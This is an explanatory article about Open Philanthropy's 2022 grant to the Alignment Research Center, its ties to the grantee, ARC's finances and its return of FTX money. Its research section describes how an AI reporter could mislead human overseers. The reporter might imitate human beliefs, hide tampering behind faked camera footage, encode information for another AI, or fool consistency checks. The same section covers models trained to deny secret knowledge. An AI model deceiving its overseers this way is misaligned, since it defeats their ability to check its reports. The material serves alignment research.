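# Open Philanthropy's 2022 general-support grant to the Alignment Research Center

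## The March 2022 grant and the reasons given for it

In March 2022 the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $265,000 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does theoretical research on AI alignment. The grant was for general support, so ARC could spend it on any part of its work.

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that act as their developers and users intend. Developers train a modern AI model on examples and reward the outputs that score well, rather than writing out the behaviour they want rule by rule. A capable model may therefore learn to score well in ways that nobody wanted. Human reviewers can catch this as long as they can check the outputs. Much of the research in the field, including ARC's, concerns what to do when a model's work is too complex for them to check.

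Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, give mainly through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, METR's profile of the grantmaker's co-founder. METR is a nonprofit that began as a team inside ARC. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, funds many of them.

Paul Christiano founded ARC after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 27 April 2021) gave ARC's focus as "intent alignment", the narrow aim of building a system that tries to do what its operators want. He has since advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. ARC was still tiny at the time of the grant. Its early 2022 notice, *ARC is hiring!*, listed two research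 staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and plans to hire one or two more early that year.

The US tax authority recognised ARC as a tax-exempt charity in March 2022, the month of the grant, according to the ruling date in Holdings' nonprofit profile, *Alignment Research Center*. The two events may be connected, because a US private foundation takes on extra legal duties when it gives to an organisation without that status. But no public document links them, and ARC had already raised several hundred thousand dollars in 2021, before the ruling.

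### What Open Philanthropy published

Open Philanthropy published three short sentences about the grant. It named the recipient, gave the amount and stated that the grant was for general support. It described ARC as developing alignment strategies that can be "adopted by industry today and scaled to future machine learning systems", and placed the grant within its focus area of potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence.

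Only the second sentence bears on why ARC in particular should get the money, and it sets two conditions that are hard to meet together. A strategy that industry can adopt today has to fit the way companies already train models, at a cost they will accept. A strategy that scales has to keep working on models far more capable than the current ones. Having people rate a model's answers, for example, easily meets the first condition, but the ratings become less reliable as the answers get harder to judge. ARC held itself to a very strict version of the second condition, aiming in its hiring notice for strategies that would work however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the models worked internally. It looked for recruits who would enjoy proposing algorithms and then finding counterexamples to them.

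The sentence is also close to ARC's description of itself. In its 2022 Form 990, the annual return that US nonprofits file with the tax authority, ARC wrote of a strategy that could be "adopted in the industry today" and scale "gracefully" to later systems, according to extracts on the data site Intellispect. Open Philanthropy probably adapted ARC's wording, although no document confirms this. The sentence describes what ARC was attempting but does not estimate its chances of success or compare the grant with other uses of the money.

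Open Philanthropy has explained some other grants at length. Its write-up of a March 2017 grant to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit, is among its longest and covers most of what is missing for the ARC grant (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

| | ARC, March 2022 | OpenAI, March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $265,000 | $30 million |
| Term | Not given | Three years, at $10 million a year |
| Case for the grant | One sentence on ARC's work | A full section, resting mainly on a partnership that included a board seat |
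| Reservations | Not given | An earlier disagreement with OpenAI over distributing AI broadly |
| Plan for review | Not given | Informal reviews each year and a deeper one before any renewal, with key questions listed |
| How the grant came about | Not given | OpenAI's first approach, office visits, talks with other organisations and advisers |
| Ties between the two sides | Not given | A section of disclosures |

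Neither text gives a budget for the money. The comparison is also uneven, because the OpenAI grant was 113 times as large and Open Philanthropy said it wrote about that grant "largely because of its size and unusual structure". The short ARC entry follows a policy that was already more than five years old.

Until 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote in depth about most grants. Its post *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant* gave two reasons for sometimes writing very little. Clear explanation takes staff time, and other considerations can weigh against it, such as a grantee's discomfort with what the staff would want to share. *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016) then ended the practice of detailed write-ups for every grant. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, reported that two blog posts on the case for working on AI risk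 had taken more than 70 hours of his own time and still gave only a broad outline. He also said the public could easily misread the organisation's thinking on AI risk. A grant without a detailed write-up would normally get a database entry with its date, amount and recipient, and a link to the focus area. The ARC entry contains only those details and one descriptive sentence.

According to the same post, staff had begun writing their recommendations in internal documents, and other staff produced any public version separately. If that was still the practice in 2022, someone at Open Philanthropy wrote a fuller case for ARC than the one on its grant page, and the public has not seen it.

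Some people in the effective altruism movement, a network of donors and researchers to which many of Open Philanthropy's grantees belong, have objected to this arrangement. They argue that publishing a few paragraphs on each million-dollar grant, or excerpts from the application, would take little effort and would let outsiders find mistakes. Defenders of short entries answer that any published analysis contains errors and that staff would lose time dealing with complaints about them. The ARC grant was well below a million dollars, so the critics' proposal might not have covered it.

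### The size of the grant

ARC spent $153,352 in 2021 on income of $475,650, according to its first Form 990, as listed on Siviq, another nonprofit data site. The grant was about 1.7 times that year's spending and 56% of that year's income. The next return supports these figures. It shows a surplus of $3,040,852 for 2022 and net assets of $3,363,150 at the end of the year, which implies that ARC started 2022 with $322,298, exactly the net assets it had reported for the end of 2021.

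However, the ratio of 1.7 makes the grant look larger than it was. ARC's first year was short, since Christiano announced the organisation only in late April, and its top officer drew no pay. Spending then rose to $1,425,170 in 2022, partly because ARC hired six people for a new project to test the capabilities of advanced AI systems. At that rate, the $265,000 grant would have lasted less than ten weeks.

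ARC was offering researchers between $150,000 and $400,000 a year, so the grant would have paid for about one researcher for a year. ARC already had $322,298 in reserve, enough for two more years of spending at the 2021 rate. Together, the reserve and the grant came to $587,298, which would have covered two new researchers at the middle of the salary range for about a year, at a cost of about $550,000. In December 2021, ARC was hiring but not looking for donations. This suggests that the grant was meant to help ARC grow rather than to keep it running.

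For Open Philanthropy the sum was small. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* has several other grants for work on AI risk under the same month:

- $13,277,348 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends
- $2,728,319 to Rethink Priorities for research on AI governance
- $1,443,540 to Hofvarpnir Studios for a computing cluster
- $444,000 to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung for policy analysis

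The database also has $24 million that month for the Arc Institute, an unrelated scientific research organisation with a confusingly similar name.

An outside donor would have found ARC hard to assess in March 2022. It had published some research posts by Christiano and one long report, but it had no public accounts. The tax authority received its first Form 990 on 4 August 2022, five months after the grant, according to the filing dates in Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*. Donors therefore could not make the usual comparison between a charity's output and its budget, and there seems to be no published estimate of ARC's cost-effectiveness from that period. They had to rely on their judgement of the research and of Christiano. Open Philanthropy was unusually well placed to make that judgement because its people and ARC's had worked together for years.

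### Professional ties between funder and grantee

Karnofsky is the most important link between the two organizations. ARC's return for 2022 listed him as secretary and treasurer with a seat on the board, working one hour a week without pay. He was also running Open Philanthropy. He had been its chief executive and later its co-chief executive, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, and he stepped down in July 2023, as his successor recalled in Good Ventures' *Give & Learn*. The extracts from ARC's return cover all of 2022 and give no starting dates, so they do not show whether he was already on the board in March. Cause IQ's list of officers for 2023 includes him as a past treasurer, so he had left that post by the end of that year.

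Daniel Dewey, another member of ARC's board in 2022, had also worked for Open Philanthropy, and was working there full-time on AI risk when it set out its plans for 2016. Neither Karnofsky nor Dewey is on ARC's more recent list of board members, which consists of Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin.

Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, which named him as one of its technical advisors in its March 2017 write-up on OpenAI, where he was then a researcher. *Paul Christiano*, an undated EA Forum profile, lists him in the same role while running ARC. The two positions therefore seem to have overlapped, though the profile does not show whether they did in March 2022.

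The fourth tie is ARC's first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote with Christiano and Xu. It came out in December 2021, three months before the grant, and concerns how to train an AI system to report what it knows. Cotra remained involved in Open Philanthropy's AI work, and its *Blog Posts* include a November 2023 call for AI research proposals under Cotra's name.

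In a public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that many of its staff have close ties to the organisations it funds, and that these ties provide useful context but also create conflicts of interest. Staff who investigate grants must disclose connections such as family members, close friends, former employers and professional mentors. The legal team then decides which conflicts are material. It can require the investigator to tell the people who approve the grant, to let an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, or to withdraw. These steps are internal, and the summary contains no promise to publish them. The summary describes the policy as of 2025 or shortly before, and the rules may have been different in March 2022.

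Open Philanthropy published no disclosure or recusal for the ARC grant and did not name the investigator. Karnofsky may have stayed out of the decision entirely, or he may have approved it.

There is a good case that the ties helped. Few people in 2022 could judge theoretical alignment work, and a funder that avoided everyone it knew would have been left with applicants it could not evaluate. Cotra had seen ARC's research from the inside. A board seat can also let a funder oversee a grantee, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy had presented Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board as a main benefit of its grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky took no pay from ARC.

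But a person can favour an organisation without being paid by it, and an officer of a nonprofit has a duty to want it to succeed. Karnofsky also wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy put strong weight on the views of outside experts, such as its technical advisors on AI. Christiano was one of those advisors, so one of the people the staff would ordinarily have consulted on this application was the applicant. An independent reviewer could have dealt with that problem, and a sentence on the grant page could have recorded the review. Open Philanthropy had published a disclosure of this kind for OpenAI. The lack of one here is a fair criticism of how it reported the grant, but not evidence that the decision was bad.

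Open Philanthropy appears never to have published a review of the grant. Its list of grants to ARC has two entries, with no evaluation of either. When it announced the second grant, in November 2022, it mentioned the March support but didn't report what ARC had done with it. The renewal was for a larger sum and had a stated term of two years, which suggests that the staff were satisfied, but Karnofsky also held posts at both organizations that year. A review would have had to cover all of ARC's work, because general-support money is pooled with the recipient's other funds.

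## Eliciting latent knowledge, the research ARC was doing

ARC's first report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), was the best evidence an outsider had in March 2022 of what ARC could do. "Latent" knowledge here is information that a model uses in its internal calculations but leaves out of its output. The problem, ELK for short, is how to get a model to reveal this information even when people cannot check the answer. The report did not offer a solution. ARC described the main contribution, in an announcement titled *ARC's first technical report*, as a collection of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard.

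### The diamond in the vault

The report's main example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. Its locks, traps and sensors are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs them. The system chooses what to do in three steps:

1. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
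2. A person, or a model trained to imitate that person's ratings, judges whether the predicted footage looks good.
3. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage gets a high rating.

Suppose that under one of these sequences a thief will put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera and then leave with the real one. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to take the screen into account, since otherwise it would predict an empty pedestal. Its internal calculations therefore include the tampering and the theft, but its output is only a video of a diamond, so the person watching approves the plan. Because the search looks for plans with good footage, it will pick plans that fake the footage whenever those are easier to find than plans that keep the diamond safe.

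ARC proposes questioning the model through a second output, the reporter, which developers would add to the predictor. The reporter would share the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on simple cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell exactly what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, but they could not rule out that training would produce a reporter that does not answer honestly in those harder cases.

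ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which answers from what the predictor has worked out. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, for example, the direct translator finds the point that holds the diamond and describes it with a phrase like "in the thief's bag". ARC fears getting a human simulator instead, which takes the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and answers with that.

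| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the thief in view of the camera | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in view of the camera | No | No | Yes |
| The thief hides the theft behind a perfect screen | No | Yes | Not reliably |

Training measures how far the reporter's answers differ from human labels, a score called the loss. When people can label a case correctly, the true answer is also the answer a person would give, so the two reporters give the same answers throughout the training data and have the same loss. More labels of this kind would not distinguish them, because they differ only where people cannot label reliably. Wrong labels would even give the human simulator a lower loss, because it copies people's mistakes.

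*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that the name "human simulator" can mislead. Many reporters that don't imitate a person could also answer all the training questions correctly and go wrong later, so a training method that ruled out only imitation would not exclude them.

### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC approached the problem as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker", roles that one researcher can play in turn. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible situation, including how the predictor and the humans reason, and a bad reporter that the strategy could produce there. The builder can answer that the situation is inconsistent or that training would still produce the good reporter, but not that the situation is unlikely, because one plausible failure is enough to reject a strategy.

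For the breaker's counterexample to count, the reporter's answer has to be clearly wrong, and the model has to have enough latent knowledge to understand the question and recognize the error. ARC also wanted a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the same model without safeguards. Otherwise, a less careful developer could build a more capable system for the same money.

One proposal for improving the training data has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a human could invent would get them right and still miss tricks that only an AI could invent. AI assistants could teach the human labellers more, but explaining a discovery may take far more computation than training a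 model to use it. Within ARC's budget, the predictor could still use discoveries that the assistants had not explained.

ARC therefore turned to penalties on a reporter's internal workings, such as its complexity. Training would minimise *L* + *λC*, where *L* is the loss, *C* measures the reporter's complexity, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Since *L* is the same for both reporters, training would favour the simpler one. That should be the direct translator, because it only needs to find how the predictor represents each human concept, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world and draw conclusions.

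The counterexample is a very large predictor. The human simulator's complexity depends on the human's picture of the world, which stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the translator's complexity depends on how far that picture is from the predictor's. Suppose the predictor represents a room as physical fields. To say how many people are in it, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, and then to solid objects and people. With enough layers, translation becomes more complex than simulation, and the penalty selects the human simulator, which it was meant to exclude. The authors admit that the physics example is unrealistic, but they think translation could already be complex for existing models.

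Another penalty relies on the order in which the predictor works things out. The theft comes before the final footage, so an honest reporter should be able to answer early, and training could penalise reporters that answer late. The breaker imagines a careful thief who first disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is disabled, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that the thief will take it. A reporter trained to answer early can answer "yes" at that point without doing the rest of the calculation.

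The most promising of these ideas was to check a reporter's answers against each other. Given two almost identical plans, one with visible tampering and one with hidden tampering, a human simulator reports the theft only when the tampering is visible. A person who compares the two answers might get suspicious. If training draws the sets of cases at random, a dishonest reporter has to give consistent answers across an enormous number of possible comparisons, so honesty might be the easiest way to pass.

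In the counterexample, the reporter learns to look consistent to a human checker. This requires that a false but consistent story exists and that finding it takes little computation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a story always exists. They also argue that the effort of finding one depends mostly on what the human can check, so for a large enough predictor it would take less computation than translation. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and say that a consistency check that favours honesty may well exist. Consistency therefore failed ARC's test much less clearly than complexity did.

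### The 2022 prize contest

In January 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to take the builder's role. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample published so far, with a deadline of 15 February. Entrants only had to make ARC come up with a new counterexample, not solve the whole problem.

ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. ARC found some of the ideas and counterexamples new, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered.

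More than half of the winning entries that ARC listed proposed rewarding the reporter if its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should help because they pack a lot of information into a simple form. However, the reporter could also use its answers as a code. If no one can check what it says about the far side of the moon, for example, it can choose those answers to pass on whatever information the second AI needs.

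Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. For example, a thief might put up the screen a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The attempts are nearly identical, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor but describes a very different world, so an honest reporter's answers would also jump.

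Other winners suggested training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, starting with a predictor so simple that honesty is the easiest way for its reporter to answer. Each later reporter would need only a small update from the previous one. This approach fails if a stronger predictor learns a second, different way of modelling the world. Learning to translate the new model could be harder than adding a human simulator for that part.

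The contest was also meant for recruitment. Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* in January 2022 that it existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC". An ARC employee commented that someone with a technical degree but no background in alignment would be a "pretty good fit" for the work if they produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours. Most of the ideas were familiar, but that matters less for recruitment, and ARC had said from the start that it was not rewarding only new ideas.

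Karnofsky also entered the contest, spending 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 had he been eligible. A footnote to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* confirms that he was already on ARC's board that January, two months before the grant, a point ARC's tax return leaves open.

ARC offered the prizes in its own name and credited no outside funder in the rules or the results. No public document connects the prizes to the grant, although their total is close to the size of the grant and the contest closed only weeks before it. ARC promised the prizes before the grant, and its reserve at the start of the year was enough to pay for them. But the prizes would have used up 85% of that reserve, leaving ARC with much less for new researchers than one would expect from its 2021 accounts.

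### Objections and ARC's replies

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of a model's "knowledge" and don't expect one before someone solves the problem. Critics can object that without a definition, nobody could tell whether a reporter had revealed what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues rely on three signs that a model knows the answer to a question: the question is about something concrete with visible effects, the model can predict how people use the relevant words, and some part of its calculation tracks the fact and improves its predictions by doing so. A model that predicts the screen in front of the camera meets all three conditions.

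ARC also sets unclear cases aside. If an AI understands viruses and its users blame disease on bad air, it is hard to say what an honest answer to a question about bad air would be, so ARC does not count a strange answer as a failure. Excluding such cases has been reasonable so far, because every proposal has failed in a case where the model clearly knew the truth. It would be harder to defend if a proposal survived, because developers would then want to confirm that the reporter was telling them everything important, and they would need a better account of knowledge than a list of signs. ARC argues that reaching that stage would already be major progress.

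The focus on the worst case is more controversial. Many machine learning researchers objected that theoretical alignment work gets too little feedback and is too weakly connected to real risks. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" shares many of these concerns, but replies that the game provides its own feedback, since a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. It also warns that a method that works only while people can outwit the AI could fail soon after that changes, with little warning and no time to develop another.

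The argument about timing is a good reason for some people to do this work. But ARC's standard rejects methods that might work on every model people actually build. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one person suggested rewarding a model for thinking in concepts that people share. Another replied that such a model might predict less well and lose out to less careful competitors. The second commenter conceded that the idea might work in practice if the loss was small and developers coordinated, but said that ARC wasn't looking for that kind of solution. A counterexample from ARC therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but gives little indication of how often it would fail.

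There may also be no worst-case solution. Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The authors thought the work would be worthwhile even without a solution, because experimenters can use a list of ways training can go wrong to decide what to measure.

### Experiments on real models

In 2021 ARC thought the problem was hard to study by experiment because models were still too weak. Even with better models, researchers need to know the right answer to score a reporter, and the dangerous cases are those in which nobody knows it. Experiments therefore have to use substitutes, such as questions whose answers the researchers know but keep out of the training data.

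Burns and colleagues made an early attempt to elicit latent knowledge in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Without using human labels, they searched a model's internal activity for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. This simple consistency check has the weakness that ARC had described a year earlier, because a signal for what people believe would also pass it.

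*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an undated project page from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, says the most common approach in practice has been some version of asking the model what it thinks. This is reasonable when people can check the answer, but when they cannot, a truthful model and one that has learned to say what people expect may be equally convincing.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to act on a fact but deny knowing it. One model, for instance, replied as though the user were a woman. The researchers then tested whether various techniques helped an AI auditor guess the secret. One of the most effective was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue. Because the researchers had planted the secrets, they could check the auditor's guesses. But the secrets were facts that people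 easily understand, so they do not test ARC's hardest cases, in which a model's concepts have no simple human equivalent.

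## The returned FTX money and ARC's finances since

In 2022 ARC also received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, nearly five times as much as Open Philanthropy had recommended that March. The foundation was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and its Future Fund paid for work on the long-term future, including AI safety.

FTX collapsed that November, when customers tried to withdraw deposits it no longer had. The Future Fund's team resigned just before FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded it, and that they expected the fund to break many of its promises to grantees. ARC had already received its money and had to decide whether to keep it.

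In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would return the full $1.25 million. It expected that the bankruptcy might leave the right way to return the money unclear for some time, and promised to set the money aside until it was clear. It reserved the right to reconsider if the situation changed, for example if customers and creditors were "unexpectedly made whole".

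ARC called the decision particularly straightforward in its own case, because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the decision was harder for organisations that had poorer prospects of raising more money and had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX.

ARC's accounts support this reasoning. Intellispect's extract of ARC's 2022 tax return lists $1,250,000 under "other liabilities". This is almost certainly the FTX money, although the extract does not name the creditor. ARC held $4,707,016 in cash at the end of 2022. Repaying FTX would have left it with about $3.46 million, enough for more than two years at its 2022 rate of spending.

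### The debate over returning FTX grants

Other grantees faced the same question, and many worried about clawbacks, in which the administrators of a bankrupt company recover payments it made before it failed. On 12 November Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that grantees had no duty to return money for work they had already done. He said an electricity company would not refund what FTX had paid it, and he saw no reason to ask more of charity workers. He suggested that grantees who could no longer do the work might return part of the money, once it was clear that customers would get it.

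Yudkowsky did accept one argument for repayment. FTX's founder had claimed to be making money in order to do good, so returning the grants might discourage the next person tempted to commit fraud for a good cause. But Yudkowsky thought this should be left to people who could easily afford it.

A self-described outsider to the effective altruism movement replied in *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*. The author read Yudkowsky's post as mainly about money that grantees had already spent, and complained that the movement had no clear position on unspent money. The author argued that grantees should set unspent money aside until the bankruptcy court could ask for it. In the author's view, FTX had no right to give away its customers' money, so an agreement to spend it on good causes carried no weight. The author added that without the grants, the money would have stayed in FTX's account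 and gone to creditors, and thought that volunteering it would help the movement distance itself from the fraud.

Yudkowsky warned in capital letters that this was probably very bad legal advice, and that nobody should act on it without hearing from a lawyer. According to a set of answers for grantees quoted in the same post, one danger was that a grantee that returned money outside the proper legal channels might have to pay it a second time.

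Another commenter questioned how much of the money was stolen. If administrators recovered most of the losses elsewhere, a fair repayment might be only 20% of each grant, and legal fees might use up much of whatever grantees sent back. Someone else asked about grants from early 2022, when FTX might still have been solvent. The author conceded that a solvent company's gift would be legitimate, but believed FTX had mixed customers' deposits with its own money from the beginning and never had profits it was clearly free to give away.

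ARC's decision depends on that last point, since it dated its grant only to "earlier in 2022" and gave no argument that the money had belonged to customers even then. Its position was otherwise cautious. Setting the money aside avoided the risk of paying twice, and Yudkowsky's exemption for finished work hardly applied, because ARC still had most of the money. ARC also promised more than the clawbacks post had called for, since the $1.25 million included any of the grant it had already spent.

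### Whether customers were made whole

In 2024 ARC added one sentence to its statement to report that it had returned the grant, "less legal and administrative expenses", to the FTX bankruptcy estate, the pool of assets from which creditors are paid. ARC did not say in which month it returned the money or how much it deducted, and it did not mention its earlier condition about customers being made whole.

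That condition had looked unlikely in November 2022, when one commenter in the clawbacks debate put the chance of recovering almost all the money at about 20%. But in January 2024, FTX's lawyers told the court that they expected to repay customers in full. In October the court approved a plan to pay most of them more than their accounts had been worth when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and payments began in February 2025.

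Whether this made customers whole depends on whether their losses are measured in dollars or in cryptocurrency. The plan valued their holdings at November 2022 prices, and the price of bitcoin had more than tripled by the time the court approved the plan. A customer who had held one bitcoin at FTX would get back its old dollar value with interest, which was far too little to buy another. ARC never defined "made whole", so it could have meant either measure.

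ARC may also have returned the money before any of this was known. Its liabilities at the end of 2022 included the $1.25 million, but a year later they totaled only about $277,000, judging by its assets and its surplus for the year. ARC may have returned the money in 2023 and announced it later, or it may still have held the money but changed how it was recorded.

ARC did not break a promise in either case, because it had said only that it "may" change its decision. But if it paid in 2024, a sentence explaining why it went ahead would have been useful to other grantees. The deduction for legal expenses suggests that ARC took legal advice, and the estate may have had a legal claim to the money.

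### Open Philanthropy's second grant

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended another $1.25 million for two years of general support to ARC. FTX collapsed that same month, and the FTX grant had been for the same amount, so Open Philanthropy may have been one of the supporters ready to replace that money.

No document confirms this. Open Philanthropy did not mention FTX when it described the grant, and ARC had grown so quickly that year that a larger renewal would have made sense anyway.

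Open Philanthropy set up a programme for Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse. Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, listed it under support for the effective altruism community, whereas the ARC grant came under risks from advanced AI. ARC's money therefore probably came through the ordinary grant process. Berger, who was running Open Philanthropy at the time, also reported that its available assets had lost almost half their value during 2022, so it was making up for the loss of FTX's funding with less money of its own.

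Karnofsky held posts at both Open Philanthropy and ARC in 2022, so he would have been well placed to know whether Open Philanthropy was likely to replace the FTX money. If he did know, ARC's choice to give up $1.25 million was less risky than it looked from outside.

Good Ventures seems to have paid the second grant in one instalment. Granted AI, a site that compiles foundations' tax returns, lists $265,000 from Good Ventures to ARC for 2022 and about $1.3 million for 2023. The two grants totalled $1,515,000, or about a tenth of ARC's income for those two years.

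### Income and spending, 2022 to 2024

ARC's finances grew quickly, then shrank when its evaluations team left. The figures below come from its Form 990s, as reported by Intellispect for 2022, Cause IQ for 2023 and Grantable for 2024. Cause IQ and Grantable don't list net assets, so the table's figures for those years are the previous year's balance plus that year's surplus or deficit.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
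|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $4,466,022 | $10,043,597 | $5,219,369 |
| Spending | $1,425,170 | $6,272,135 | $9,054,183 |
| Surplus or deficit | $3,040,852 | $3,771,462 | −$3,834,814 |
| Total assets at year end | $4,716,204 | $7,411,763 | $3,691,533 |
| Net assets at year end | $3,363,150 | $7,134,612 (calculated) | $3,299,798 (calculated) |

Wages were ARC's largest cost in 2022, at $671,392. ARC also gave $262,000 in grants, mostly to individuals. This is close to the total it had awarded in the ELK contest, so the contest probably took up almost a fifth of the year's budget.

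ARC had eight employees in 2022 and 28 in 2023. In its 2023 return it described theoretical research and evaluations as separate programmes, but the published extracts do not show how much it spent on each. The theory team hired two people that year and hosted five visiting researchers, so most of the growth must have been in evaluations.

### The main donors

The largest known donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in which independent assessors evaluate applications and recommend grants. Other money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, and from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that housed several of the movement's projects. Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving, also reported a grant from Longview Philanthropy.

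| Donor | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,179,000 | 2022 | General support |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $72,000 | 2022 | Retreat for ELK prizewinners |
| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $1,500,000 | Not given | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn | $3,247,000 (recommended) | 2023 | Evaluations team |
| Longview Philanthropy | $220,000 (recommended) | 2023 | Evaluations team |
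| Jaan Tallinn | $197,000 (recommended) | 2024 | General support |

Tallinn's first grant was worth nearly half of ARC's income for 2022. A copy of the donations database OpenBook saved in March 2026 dates the grant to 1 December, after FTX's collapse. Tallinn may therefore also have been among the supporters ARC had in mind, although the assessors could have recommended the grant before the collapse. *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023) describes the retreat grant without naming ARC as the recipient, but OpenBook lists ARC.

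Cause IQ also lists $1,846,000 for the evaluations team from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away. This is probably Tallinn's money too. In the comments on *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024), a reader listed Tallinn's largest gifts of the year, including one of exactly $1,846,000 for the same team. Founders Pledge had handled other donations for Tallinn, so adding the two sums would probably count the same money twice.

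Open Philanthropy's March grant, Tallinn's first grant and the retreat money made up about $2.5 million of ARC's 2022 income. Almost $2 million came from other sources, and the undated Effective Ventures grant could account for most of that.

### The separation of METR

By 2023 much of the money was for ARC Evals, which tested whether AI models could do dangerous things such as copying themselves to new servers and earning money to keep running. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team early access to GPT-4 and Claude. The team concluded that these models could not yet manage even fairly basic steps towards surviving on their own.

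According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC and took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, on 4 December. ARC later made a grant of $4,553,935 to the new nonprofit for "program spin-off", according to Kindora, a site for fundraisers. ARC almost certainly paid this grant in 2024. Kindora dates it to 2025, but the income, spending and assets the site gives for ARC are those of 2024, and Grantable lists a single grant of $4.5 million in ARC's return for that year.

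The transfer made up half of ARC's spending in 2024 and equalled nearly two-thirds of its net assets at the start of that year. Without it, ARC would have had a surplus of about $719,000. The large deficit therefore came from splitting one organisation into two, and is not evidence that the theory work was running out of money.

ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists METR's 2024 income as $13,639,155 and its year-end net assets as exactly equal to that year's surplus, so METR had no earlier balance. If METR counted the transfer as income, ARC supplied a third of the total.

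Some staff were also on both payrolls during the year. METR's tax return lists $94,127 in pay from a related organisation for Kyle Scott, METR's secretary and treasurer, and ARC reported paying him the same amount. Five other METR employees each received between $52,375 and $84,127 from a related organisation, presumably also ARC. The $4.5 million that ARC spent apart from the transfer therefore still includes some evaluation costs. If ARC returned the FTX money in 2024 and counted it as an expense, the figure includes that money too.

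### Funding in 2025 and 2026

ARC's finances are much harder to follow after 2024. It filed its 2022 and 2023 returns in mid-November of the following year. On that schedule, it would have filed its 2025 return only a few weeks before early December 2026, and the donation databases do not include it yet.

In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of grants still included only two to ARC, both from 2022. The second grant's two-year term would have ended around late 2024. There is no public sign of further support since the funder became Coefficient Giving.

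The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed METR among its recommendations in both 2025 and 2026, but did not list ARC in either year. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the 2026 round. ARC may not have applied, and it could have private donors who do not publish their gifts. It also accepts donations from the public through the payment site every.org, which ARC's *Donating via every.org* recommends for gifts of up to $50,000.

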